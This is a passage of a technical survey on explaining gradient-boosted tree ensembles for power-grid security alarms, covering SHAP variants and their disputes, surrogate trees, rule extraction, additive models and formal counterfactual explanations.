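TreeSHAP records at each node what proportion of the sets of inputs of each size reach it, which avoids listing the sets one by one. This is enough because the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on a set's size. At each leaf, the algorithm compares the sets with and without each input on the path and multiplies the difference by the leaf's output. An ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

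This is the path-dependent version, which fills in missing inputs from the proportions of training states at each test. The interventional version uses a sample of background states $D$ instead. It keeps the known inputs of the present state, copies the missing ones from a background state, runs the tree, and averages over the sample:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} f(x_S, z_{\bar S})$$

Here $z_{\bar S}$ stands for the background state's values of the inputs outside $S$. With all 20 states as background, the two versions give different answers for the same prediction:

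| Method | SHAP value of H | SHAP value of R |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests H first | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests R first | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Original definition, either tree | 0.483 | 0.317 |

Every row adds up to 0.8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.2. The two trees make the same prediction for every state, and the previous section showed that they are equally good. Yet the path-dependent version ranks H first for one tree and R first for the other.

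Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, construct a similar pair of trees that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce. The top-ranked input differs between the two for at least 27% of the data. They also show that the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP does not converge to the original definition as the training set grows. Calling TreeSHAP exact therefore means that it computes the Shapley formula exactly for a particular way of filling in missing inputs.

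The interventional version depends only on the model's outputs and is now the default in the standard software, but it needs a good background sample. According to Filom and colleagues, the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 states. A larger sample makes the values more accurate but the calculation proportionally slower.

The choice may matter less for averages over many predictions than for one alarm. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. They ranked 13 inputs by importance with both versions, and the two rankings nearly agreed. Removing the top inputs and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Two older importance measures did about as well on that test, so it gives no reason to prefer SHAP for overall rankings. Operators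 need explanations of single predictions, though, which the older measures cannot provide.

The interventional version can also explain a model's error instead of its score, which helps the engineers who maintain the model. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but its start was clear in a plot of one room's contribution to the error. The same kind of plot also revealed a real, temporary, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's records. Mislabelled sensors on a grid could likewise go unnoticed in the overall error.

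### What SHAP revealed about grid frequency

A European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency drops when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Kruse and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict how unsteady the frequency would be in each hour from 2015 to 2019 in continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain, which are synchronised separately. The model had 66 inputs, including demand, prices, generation by type, forecast errors and ramps (changes from one hour to the next). It predicted the largest deviation in the hour, the fastest change around the start of the hour, the accumulated deviation, and the mean squared deviation, which indicates how hard the grid's automatic controls had to work.

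Kruse and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of variation explained, and compared the ensemble with a forecast that repeats the average daily pattern. The ensemble scored 3.2 times as high for continental Europe, 6.9 times for the Nordic area and 14.7 times for Great Britain. These multiples are less impressive than they sound because the daily pattern was a weak baseline. No model can explain more than 100% of the variation, so the British daily pattern explained less than 7%. Hours were also assigned to training and testing at random, so many test hours were close in time to training hours, which probably inflates the results.

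Using only information available a day ahead, the ensemble still beat the daily pattern by factors of 2.3 in continental Europe and 8.9 in Great Britain. In the Nordic area, the full model did 2.5 times as well as the day-ahead model. SHAP showed that this was because errors in forecasting demand and generation were by far the most important inputs for the largest deviations there. In continental Europe the change in demand mattered most, and in Great Britain wind and solar power did.

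The most persuasive result concerns power stations that change their output at the start of the hour. The same fuel could have opposite effects in different areas. Rising output from hard coal, for example, pushed the frequency one way in continental Europe and the other way in Great Britain. Kruse and colleagues explained this by how fast each type of station ramps relative to others in its area. Fast types drive the jump in frequency, which slower types offset. Hard coal stations are relatively fast in continental Europe, where nuclear and lignite stations ramp more slowly, but relatively slow in Great Britain. British gas stations were the only exception. They provide most of the balancing power there, so they respond to the frequency as well as affecting it.

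In continental Europe, nuclear ramps correlate positively with the rate of frequency change, but their SHAP values show a negative effect, as the ramps' slowness would suggest. SHAP also revealed thresholds in how changes in demand affect control effort on the continent. Changes between −7 and +25 gigawatts per hour had little effect, but beyond those limits the effect grew steeply, especially when demand fell around midnight.

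Interaction values showed that nuclear and gas ramps could change the effect of a solar ramp by up to 50%. The direction of the change is unclear. According to the main text, falling nuclear output amplifies the effect of falling solar output, but according to a figure caption, it weakens that effect.

Overall rankings can hide a factor that is dangerous only in rare conditions. Inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, had a negligible average effect in all three areas. But in Great Britain it mattered when it was extremely low, and an operator would particularly want to know about those hours.

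Kruse and colleagues make a good case for using SHAP to learn about a grid, but they did not test whether it helps operators make better decisions. They say that SHAP values suggest causes, which experts then have to confirm. They used the interventional version of SHAP because many of their inputs were strongly correlated. This version separates correlated inputs by combining values from different hours, so it may run the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a steep rise in solar power at midnight.

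### The dispute over missing inputs

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider the choice of value function a catch-22. The original definition, also called observational, accounts for the correlations between inputs. However, computing it exactly requires knowing the distribution of the missing inputs for every possible set of known ones. It can also credit an input that the model ignores if that input helps predict one that the model uses.

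Redundant inputs cause a further problem. Suppose model A has a second sensor that always agrees with H. Under the observational definition, the SHAP value of R rises from 1.875 to 2.083, and each of the two line readings gets 1.333, for a total of 2.667, less than the 2.875 that H had by itself. Low reserves now rank first, though the model gives the same score as before in every state that can occur. Grids have many redundant sensors, so engineers would have to decide which readings count as separate inputs before anyone could interpret the ranking.

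The interventional version assigns no credit to an input that the model ignores, but it evaluates the model on states that cannot exist. On a power line, for instance, voltage, current and power are physically linked. If the method takes the current from one state and the power from another, the explanation depends partly on the ensemble's output for a combination unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

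Lundberg and three colleagues replied within months in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020). They argue that the two value functions suit different purposes and that the user should choose accordingly. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a particular model, and prefer the observational one, which spreads credit over correlated inputs, for learning about the world behind the data.

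Chen and colleagues tested each claim, the first with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. For the second test, they used real gene measurements and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with the observational ranking.

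The loan test used a linear model, so its apparent evidence that people can act on SHAP values may not extend to a boosted ensemble. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when the input returns to the average. Inputs do not interact, so the difficulty with model A cannot arise. The test also counted a fall in the model's score as success, but an operator needs the real danger to fall. Neither value function can be used to distinguish a fall in the score from a fall in the danger.

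Six years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the connection between a model and a Shapley game a source of controversy. For an operator who wants to know why a particular ensemble raised an alarm, Chen and colleagues' advice is reasonable, provided that the display shows which value function was used and engineers check how the model behaves on impossible states.

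### Relevance and the corrected scores

Another objection to SHAP applies even when the inputs are independent and the calculation is exact. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction, but would not be if any were removed. They show that a relevant input can have a SHAP value of zero, that an irrelevant one can have a nonzero value, and that both can happen in the same prediction.

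*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of a tree with two yes/no inputs. The tree outputs 1 whenever the first input is true. If the first is false, the tree outputs 1.5 when the second is true and −0.5 when it is not. When both inputs are true, the first alone fixes the output at 1, but its SHAP value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25. Revealing the first input raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known, so the two effects cancel. The zero is correct as an average change in the expected output, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the first input played no part.

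Model B has a milder form of the problem. Its alarm sounds whenever the line is heavily loaded, regardless of reserves, so R does not affect the alarm. R still has a SHAP value of 1.875.

These results prove that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to yes/no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves the distribution of such functions to later research. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the fault to the Shapley formula averaging over some sets of features that should not count in an explanation.

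The remedy in Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 paper keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient reason for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With these corrected SHAP scores, an input gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They distinguish models A and B, but they also depend on where the alarm threshold lies. A cut-off at 9% probability, as in the cost example of the first section, corresponds to a score of about −2.31:

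| | Ordinary SHAP (H, R) | Corrected, alarm above 0 (H, R) | Corrected, alarm above −2.31 (H, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.875, 1.875 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Model B | 2.875, 1.875 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With the alarm at 0, the corrected scores show that restoring the reserve cannot clear model B's alarm by itself. They also lose useful information, because R's corrected score is 0 even though restoring the reserve would cut model B's estimated probability of insecurity from 98% to 56%.

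Equal scores also don't always call for the same action. Model A with the alarm at 0 and model B with the alarm at −2.31 both give 0.5 to each input. In the first case, either relieving the line or restoring the reserve clears the alarm, but in the second the operator has to do both. The operator can see what to do directly from a list of the smallest sets of changes that would clear the alarm, which the previous section described for single trees.

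The corrected scores are also hard to compute. No one has found a fast exact algorithm for them, and for a complex model even testing whether a set is a sufficient reason takes too long. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore samples the sets, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of data. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three inputs. On the three datasets with boosted trees, the average overlap was between 0.08 and 0.43 when they ranked SHAP values by size.

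Létoffé and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two methods have essentially no correlation, because the overlap reached 0.69 and 0.84 on the two datasets with single decision trees. The comparison also used general-purpose SHAP programs instead of TreeSHAP. Low overlap alone does not show which ranking would serve an operator better.

Some defenders of SHAP point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Other researchers suggest that experts should check the results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models. Kruse and colleagues were able to check the SHAP values in the frequency study because they could compare them with ramping speeds, which they knew independently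 of the model, and had no deadline. An operator with a few minutes to respond to an alarm would need engineers to have done most of that checking beforehand.

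## The case for turning the ensemble into a readable model

SHAP explains one alarm at a time, but engineers who check a model before it goes into service need to see all of it. Supporters of the third position want boosting's accuracy in a model that a person can read in full. They can train a single tree to imitate the ensemble, extract a few rules from its trees, or keep each tree shallow enough that a sum of hundreds is still readable.

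### Surrogate trees and fidelity

Engineers grow a surrogate tree like any other, except that its labels come from the ensemble instead of the simulator. They run the ensemble on a set of grid states, record its outputs and fit a small tree to them. Then they compare the two models on $N$ further states. Fidelity is the share of these on which the tree $T$ and the ensemble $f$ agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of states with } T(x) = f(x)}{N}$$

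Like accuracy, fidelity can mislead when alarms are rare. Suppose an ensemble flags 200 of 10,000 grid states. A surrogate that labels every state "secure" agrees with the ensemble on the other 9,800, so it has 98% fidelity but repeats none of the alarms. A better surrogate might repeat 150 of the alarms and raise 50 that the ensemble did not. It disagrees with the ensemble on 100 states, so its fidelity is 99%, only one point higher.

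Engineers can avoid this problem by treating the ensemble's alarms as the truth and computing recall and precision, which are both 75% for the better surrogate. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.75 for that surrogate and 0 for the one that never raises an alarm. This works only if they compute F1 for the alarms alone, because an average over both labels, weighted by their frequency, still gives the surrogate that never raises an alarm a score of 0.97.

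How much fidelity matters depends on what the surrogate is for. If the ensemble stays in service and the tree only explains it, the operator gets a wrong explanation whenever the two disagree, as Rudin objects. But engineers can also deploy the tree in place of the ensemble, as with the single tree distilled from a grid-switching controller. The operator then reads the model that is running, so the tree's own accuracy is what matters.

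Exactly one of the two models is right in each of the 100 states where the better surrogate disagrees with the ensemble. If simulation shows that the surrogate is right in 60 of these states and the ensemble in 40, the surrogate makes 20 fewer errors than the ensemble, but if the numbers are reversed, it makes 20 more. A surrogate that will replace the ensemble therefore needs the same test against simulated outcomes as any other tree, with missed dangers and false alarms counted separately.

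### Trustee and the shortcuts it exposed

The most detailed work on surrogate trees for operators comes from computer networks. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, a program that extracts a tree from any model it can query. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

1. Label the training data with the model's own outputs.
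2. Draw 30% of the data at random, split the draw into a training part and a test part, and grow a tree on the training part.
3. Find the test cases on which the tree disagrees with the model, and add them to the data again with the model's outputs, so that later draws contain more of the difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
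5. Prune that tree to the ten branches that handle the most cases.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are ten pruned trees, and keep the one that agrees most often with the other nine.

Trustee thus grows 500 trees and returns one. The last step guards against returning a tree that happens to differ from most of the others. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without this step, most of the resulting trees agreed closely with one another, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time on average. Step 3 made little difference for small trees. For the largest, which had up to 1,491 nodes, it cut the size by about a fifth and raised fidelity by two or three percent.

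The pruning step would be risky on a grid. It ranks branches by the number of cases they handle, so if only 2% of states raise an alarm, the alarm branches are likely to be removed first. Trustee's random draws also rely on the classes being about equally common. Jacobs and colleagues had one case in which some attacks were extremely rare, and they first added copies of those attacks. Grid engineers would have to do the same and then measure fidelity again on data with the real proportions.

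In that case, a random forest recognised 13 kinds of attack with near-perfect scores. The unpruned surrogate had 899 nodes and was unreadable. When Jacobs and colleagues pruned it to three branches, its root showed that the forest could identify every Heartbleed attack by the size of the largest packet in the server's replies. Heartbleed attacks make a server leak the contents of its memory. When they removed that input, the total time between reply packets separated the attacks almost as well. This was because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between messages. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the forest detected none of them.

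Another published model used 4,480 inputs to detect malicious traffic and had an F1 score of 0.999. Its surrogate relied on a packet field called time-to-live. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside, so this field indicated which traffic was malicious. On real traffic from a university campus, the model detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, and its average F1 score fell to 0.28. Simulated grid data could contain similar shortcuts, for example if engineers generated most of the insecure states from one demand scenario.

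One neural network separated traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. A surrogate tree with only three tests, each on a single byte, matched all of the model's decisions on the test data, but those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups.

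Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. The neural network's accuracy did not change, because it could use other bytes that the missing header had also shifted. The tree was therefore an incomplete account of the network. If it had been complete, the network would have misclassified every altered sample. The network's performance fell to roughly that of a coin toss only after they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes.

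The tree had revealed a real flaw in the data, but it was a poor guide to what would change the model's output. An operator who uses a surrogate tree to choose a remedy could be misled in the same way, because the ensemble may keep the alarm on in response to correlated inputs that the tree left out. Trustee is better suited to engineers looking for faults before a model enters service. Even then, Jacobs and colleagues point out that although a single shortcut proves a model unsound, the model may still be unsound if engineers find none.

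### Exact copies

A single tree can have perfect fidelity on all possible inputs, not only on a test set. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that gives the same output as a random forest everywhere. The forest's cut-offs divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the output is constant inside each box. For a region $A$ made up of such boxes, let $\Phi(A)$ be the smallest depth a faithful tree can have. It is 0 if the forest gives the same output throughout $A$. Otherwise,

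$$\Phi(A) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \bigl[\,1 + \max\bigl(\Phi(A_{\text{left}}), \Phi(A_{\text{right}})\bigr)\bigr].$$

The algorithm tries cuts, using bounds to skip many of them. It solves the two smaller regions each cut creates in the same way and stores each result for reuse. The problem is NP-hard, and the number of boxes multiplies with each added input. With 272 measurements, as on Arowolo and colleagues' test grid, even one cut-off per measurement gives $2^{272}$ boxes.

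The copies can be much larger than the originals. Vidal and colleagues used forests of ten trees with a depth of at most 3, on six datasets. The forests had an average of 51 leaves each. Their exact copies averaged 227 leaves when the algorithm minimised leaves and 567 when it minimised depth. On a breast cancer dataset, the average for the copies reached 2,279.

Suppose nine trees each test for a different warning sign, and the alarm sounds when at least five signs are present. The nine trees have 18 leaves in total. In a single tree, a path can end only after five "yes" or five "no" answers. There are 252 ways to reach that point, so the smallest exact copy grows to 252 leaves. Here the ensemble is much easier to read than its copy, because a person can count the signs.

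Vidal and colleagues also pruned the copies by removing every split that had no training cases on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. The pruned trees had an average accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forests. On a diabetes dataset, the pruned tree was slightly more accurate than the forest, at 75.0% compared with 74.6%.

Such a tree can replace the forest with almost no loss on these data, but it is not guaranteed to explain the forest correctly in regions with no training data. Some of those regions are impossible, such as a pregnant man, but others are states that have not occurred yet, and a grid under unusual stress may enter one of them.

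### Extracting a few rules

The nine warning signs are easier to read as a sum than as a tree, and rule extraction keeps the sum but makes it short. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, illustrate it with an American survey of 4,000 people, from which they predict household income:

| Model | Rules | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
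| One decision tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| 500 boosted trees of depth 6 | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the boosted trees | 10 | 0.50 |

The ten rules close about four fifths of the gap between the single tree and the ensemble (0.22 of 0.27). The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because the single tree had only four leaves and a larger one might have done better.

Every node in every tree of the ensemble defines a candidate rule, made up of the conditions on the path from the root to that node. Let $r_j(x)$ be the average outcome among the training cases at node $j$ if case $x$ reaches that node, and 0 if it does not. The method gives each rule a weight $w_j$ and minimises

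$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Bigl(y_i - \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2$$

while allowing at most $K$ rules to have a weight other than zero. Here $y_i$ is the actual outcome for case $i$, measured from the average, and the second term discourages large weights. If the method selects a node, it may not select any node below it. Because a rule can stop partway down a tree, the method can shorten rules as well as discard them. Earlier methods that selected rules kept each one at its full length. Engineers can also set the limit on the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules.

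Choosing ten rules out of thousands is a hard search. The exact algorithm of Liu and colleagues builds up a lower bound on the objective from the solutions it has already tried, and stops when the best solution meets that bound. It chose 20 rules from 100 trees of depth 3, with about 1,000 cases, in under two seconds, while a leading commercial solver had not finished after three hours. For larger ensembles, their approximate method took about five minutes to produce a series of rule sets of different sizes from 500 trees of depth 7. An engineer can then look for the size beyond which more rules add little accuracy.

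On 25 datasets, a set of ten rules had a median $R^2$ about 10% below that of the full ensemble. Rule sets also predicted better than surrogate trees with the same number of rules. This may be partly because several rules can apply to the same case and add up, while a tree puts each case in a single leaf.

In a study of 21,023 intensive care admissions, Liu and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay. A single tree had an $R^2$ of 0.21, a boosted ensemble 0.32 and ten extracted rules 0.31. The rules work like a scorecard, in which a doctor starts from the average stay and adds the contribution of every rule that applies. For example, having 22 or more distinct groups of diagnosis codes adds 1.86 days, and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85.

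The formula uses the actual outcomes $y_i$ but not the ensemble's predictions. The extracted rules are therefore a new model built from parts of the ensemble rather than an explanation of it, and should be judged by their own accuracy. All these results come from predicting numerical quantities such as income or days. A grid engineer could predict a voltage margin in the same way, but $R^2$ measures average fit, and ten rules that fit ordinary grid states well might not cover the rare, dangerous states.

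### Boosting with shallow trees

Engineers can avoid the conversion altogether by making the ensemble readable from the start. If each tree has a depth of 1, it tests one input and its output depends on that input alone. All the trees that test line load, for instance, add up to a single step-shaped curve of line load. An ensemble of any number of such trees is therefore a constant plus one curve per input:

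$$F(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

In a tree of depth 2, each path tests at most two inputs. Adding up the leaves that depend on the same pair gives a table for that pair, so the ensemble becomes

$$F(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for converting a tree ensemble into a readable model without changing any of its predictions. The model's one-input curves can be drawn as line charts and its pairwise terms as heat maps.

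A sum of one-input curves cannot represent every danger. In the earlier example, a grid is insecure when exactly one of two switches is closed. The scores for "both open" and "both closed" always have the same total as the scores for the two mixed states, so the model cannot give both mixed states a positive score and both of the others a negative one. Adding a pairwise term, which scores the two switches together, solves this.

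The pairwise terms also help with a weakness of SHAP. Models A and B in the previous section had the same SHAP values, although restoring the reserve cleared the alarm only in model A. Model A has a pairwise term for a heavily loaded line (H) and low reserves (R), and model B has none. Part of a pairwise term can move into the curves without changing any prediction, so Yang and colleagues shift averages out of each table until all its rows and columns average zero. For model A this gives:

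| Term in model A | H yes, R yes | H yes, R no |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Curve for H | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Curve for R | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| H and R together | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Total score | 4 | −1 |

The first column matches the SHAP interaction values. But the charts also give the values for other states, so the operator can see that restoring the reserve lowers the score from 4 to −1 and clears the alarm.

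A surrogate can have this additive form too. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2024) imitates complex models with a weighted sum of one-test trees, because a single surrogate tree quickly becomes deep when it has to be accurate. The user adds trees until the sum matches the original model closely enough. The paper cites a study in which users of an earlier tool almost never examined more than two conditions at a time, which also suggests that pairwise terms are about as much as a reader can use.

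The best-known model of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. It first fits a curve for each input, taking the inputs in turn and improving each curve with shallow trees, and then fits pairwise terms to the remaining error. Ordinary boosting at depth 2 produces a model of the same form but fits the curves and pairwise terms together, in whatever order reduces the error fastest.

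Additive models can still become too large to read. With 272 inputs, a model can have up to 37,128 curves and pairwise terms, so engineers would have to remove most of them. In a simulation with ten inputs, Yang and colleagues cut 55 terms to six, and the prediction error fell from about 0.51 to about 0.43 because the discarded terms had mostly fitted noise. Removing so many terms worked because the simulated outcome depended on only five inputs and one pair.

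### What the restriction costs

Yang and colleagues also compared ordinary XGBoost ensembles of different depths with EBMs. The table shows the errors for two datasets (lower is better) and, for credit approval, the chance that the model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one (higher is better).

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | Simulated data (error) | Credit approval (ranking) |
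|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 0.662 | 1.423 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.413 | 0.509 | 0.754 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.754 |
| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.395 | 0.693 | 0.753 |
| EBM | 0.417 | 0.603 | 0.753 |

On the bicycle data, increasing the tree depth from 1 to 2 gives 93% of the improvement from increasing it to 5. The EBM's error is about 6% higher than the deepest ensemble's. On the simulated data, deeper trees do worse because the data contain no interactions among three or more inputs.

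Supporters often claim that the restriction does not reduce accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, describes the accuracy of EBMs as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. The credit data in the table support this claim, but the bicycle data show a small loss of accuracy.

Newer kinds of model now compete with unrestricted boosting as well. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 real datasets and rated models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model is rated $\Delta$ points above another, its expected share of wins is

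$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A model rated 150 Elo points below another is expected to win about 30% of their comparisons. Elo ratings count wins but not their margins, so a large gap can result from many losses as narrow as the EBM's on the bicycle data. When Erickson and colleagues tuned the models and combined several versions of each, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. Pretrained models led on small datasets even without tuning.

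These results date from 2025. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries and the leaders were rated above 1900. The paper presents pretrained models of the kind that Arowolo and colleagues used for grid security. Unrestricted boosting is therefore no longer the upper limit on accuracy.

The choice among readable models is also less clear for alarms than for quantities. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best for yes/no labels, and the properties of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best.

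None of these rankings transfers directly to simulated security assessment. Erickson and colleagues deliberately excluded data generated by a deterministic function, which is what a grid simulator produces. Because simulated labels contain no noise, deeper trees may find real interactions among three or more inputs, whereas on noisy data they would mostly overfit. Engineers can measure how much accuracy shallower trees lose on their own grid by training ensembles of depth 1, 2 and 5 on the same simulated states and comparing how many dangerous states each one misses at the same false alarm rate.

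## The case for proofs and tests of the model's behaviour

Supporters of the fourth position think operators should rely on a model because of how it performs in tests and what engineers can prove about the states they did not test. Engineers can compare ensembles by the dangerous states they miss without being able to read them. A person can read all of a small tree without learning whether a cut-off at 90% of a power line's limit is in the right place. Attributions don't settle this either, because they describe the model and not the grid.

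### Reliability without an explanation

London (2019) makes the philosophical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, using medicine as the example. To fully justify a recommendation, an expert must base it on a causal model of the domain and on principles for acting on that model. Doctors often cannot do this because their knowledge of causes is incomplete, but they still have good reason to use a treatment if careful studies show that it works. London applies the same standard to software and warns that patients suffer when people value explanations above testing.

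*Putting explainable AI in context* reports two replies. The first is that a model that detects only correlations is dangerous if nobody can interpret it. The second, from Rudin, is that a readable model could replace it anyway. London answers that readable models often take far longer to train, though fast search programs such as SPLIT have since weakened that answer for small trees. The dispute remains open, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviewed 34 publications, found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

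Grid engineers know the physics of their system, so London's comparison with unexplained treatments is weaker for them. But his case for testing is stronger, because an engineer can simulate any grid state with and without the fault, while a doctor cannot give one patient both treatments and compare the results. The reliability of these tests depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

### How much a test can show

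If a model misses a fraction $p$ of insecure states, the chance that it catches all of $n$ drawn at random is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one insecure state in 1,000, engineers therefore need to test it on about 3,000 random insecure states without a miss. If 1% of states are insecure, that means simulating about 300,000 random states. At about 42 core-seconds per simulation, the speed of the French study in the first section, a hundred cores would need 35 hours for one contingency and four years for a thousand.

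Even this guarantee covers only states drawn the same way as the test states. For example, in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar (2026) trained an XGBoost model to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Its four inputs were groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank. The model was right at 82.5% of the test sites. But it also predicted sliding at some points more than 2.5 km from any free face under weak shaking, which contradicts what engineers know about the hazard.

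Only four training sites lay in that region, and the ground had not slid at any of them. The test set was a quarter as large, so it would contain about one such site, too few to expose the flaw. Grid states under unusual stress are similarly rare, and operators need the model most in those states.

### Finding the smallest change that clears an alarm

A proof can also concern a single alarm. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs whose change can alter the prediction while all other inputs keep their values, and from which nothing can be removed. For a model $f$, a present state $v$ and a set $Z$, the condition is that

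$$\text{some state } x \text{ has}\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Z \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \neq f(v).$$

In the earlier example, models A and B raise an alarm when their score is above 0, and both do so when a line is heavily loaded (H) and reserves are low (R). Model A has two contrastive explanations, H and R, because changing either one clears the alarm. Model B has only H. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. For model A it is H and R together, and for model B it is H alone. Every sufficient reason includes at least one input from every contrastive explanation, so a program that has all the explanations of one kind can derive all those of the other kind.

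In a single tree, a computer finds these sets by comparing paths. For an ensemble it needs a solver, a general program that either finds values meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exist. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use one as follows:

1. Let all inputs vary.
2. Fix one input at its present value and have the solver look for a state with a different prediction.
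3. If the solver finds one, keep the input fixed. If it proves that there is none, free the input again.
4. Do the same for each remaining input. Those still free at the end form the contrastive explanation.

In model A, the explanation is either R or H, depending on which is fixed first. Fixing H first leaves R, and vice versa. Engineers can therefore first fix the inputs that operators cannot control, such as the wind, so that the wind appears in the explanation only if no remedy works without changing it. To find a sufficient reason, the program instead starts with every input fixed and frees each one that the solver proves unnecessary.

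Ignatiev and colleagues combine the two procedures to find a remedy and the conditions under which it is certain to work. For example, the alarm described in the second section sounds if the line is heavily loaded or reserves are low. If only the reserves are low, the combined procedure finds that restoring them will stop the alarm as long as the line stays lightly loaded, whatever the values of the other inputs.

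Ignatiev and colleagues timed these calculations on a laptop for 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. The XGBoost models had 50 trees per class, each at most 3 or 4 levels deep, and took between 7 and 60 inputs.

| Result | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 1.53 s | 0.27 s |
| Contrastive explanation | 0.78 s | 0.18 s |
| Remedy with its conditions | 2.10 s | 0.50 s |

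Every calculation finished within the limit of five minutes. The median remedy changed one input and required seven others to stay as they were.

A contrastive explanation names the inputs to change but does not minimise how far they have to move. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compute the change that is provably cheapest. If $F$ is the ensemble's score and $\tau$ the alarm threshold, the problem is

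$$\min_x \sum_j \alpha_j\,\delta_j(x_j, v_j) \quad\text{such that}\quad F(x) < \tau,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the distance that input $j$ moves and $\alpha_j$ is the cost of moving it. An operator could set a high cost for starting a power station and a low one for switching a line.

The ensemble's cut-offs divide each input's range into intervals, and moving an input within its interval does not change the model's score. The solver can therefore choose an interval for each input instead of an exact value. It also chooses one leaf per tree, consistent with those intervals, and adds up the leaf values to check the score.

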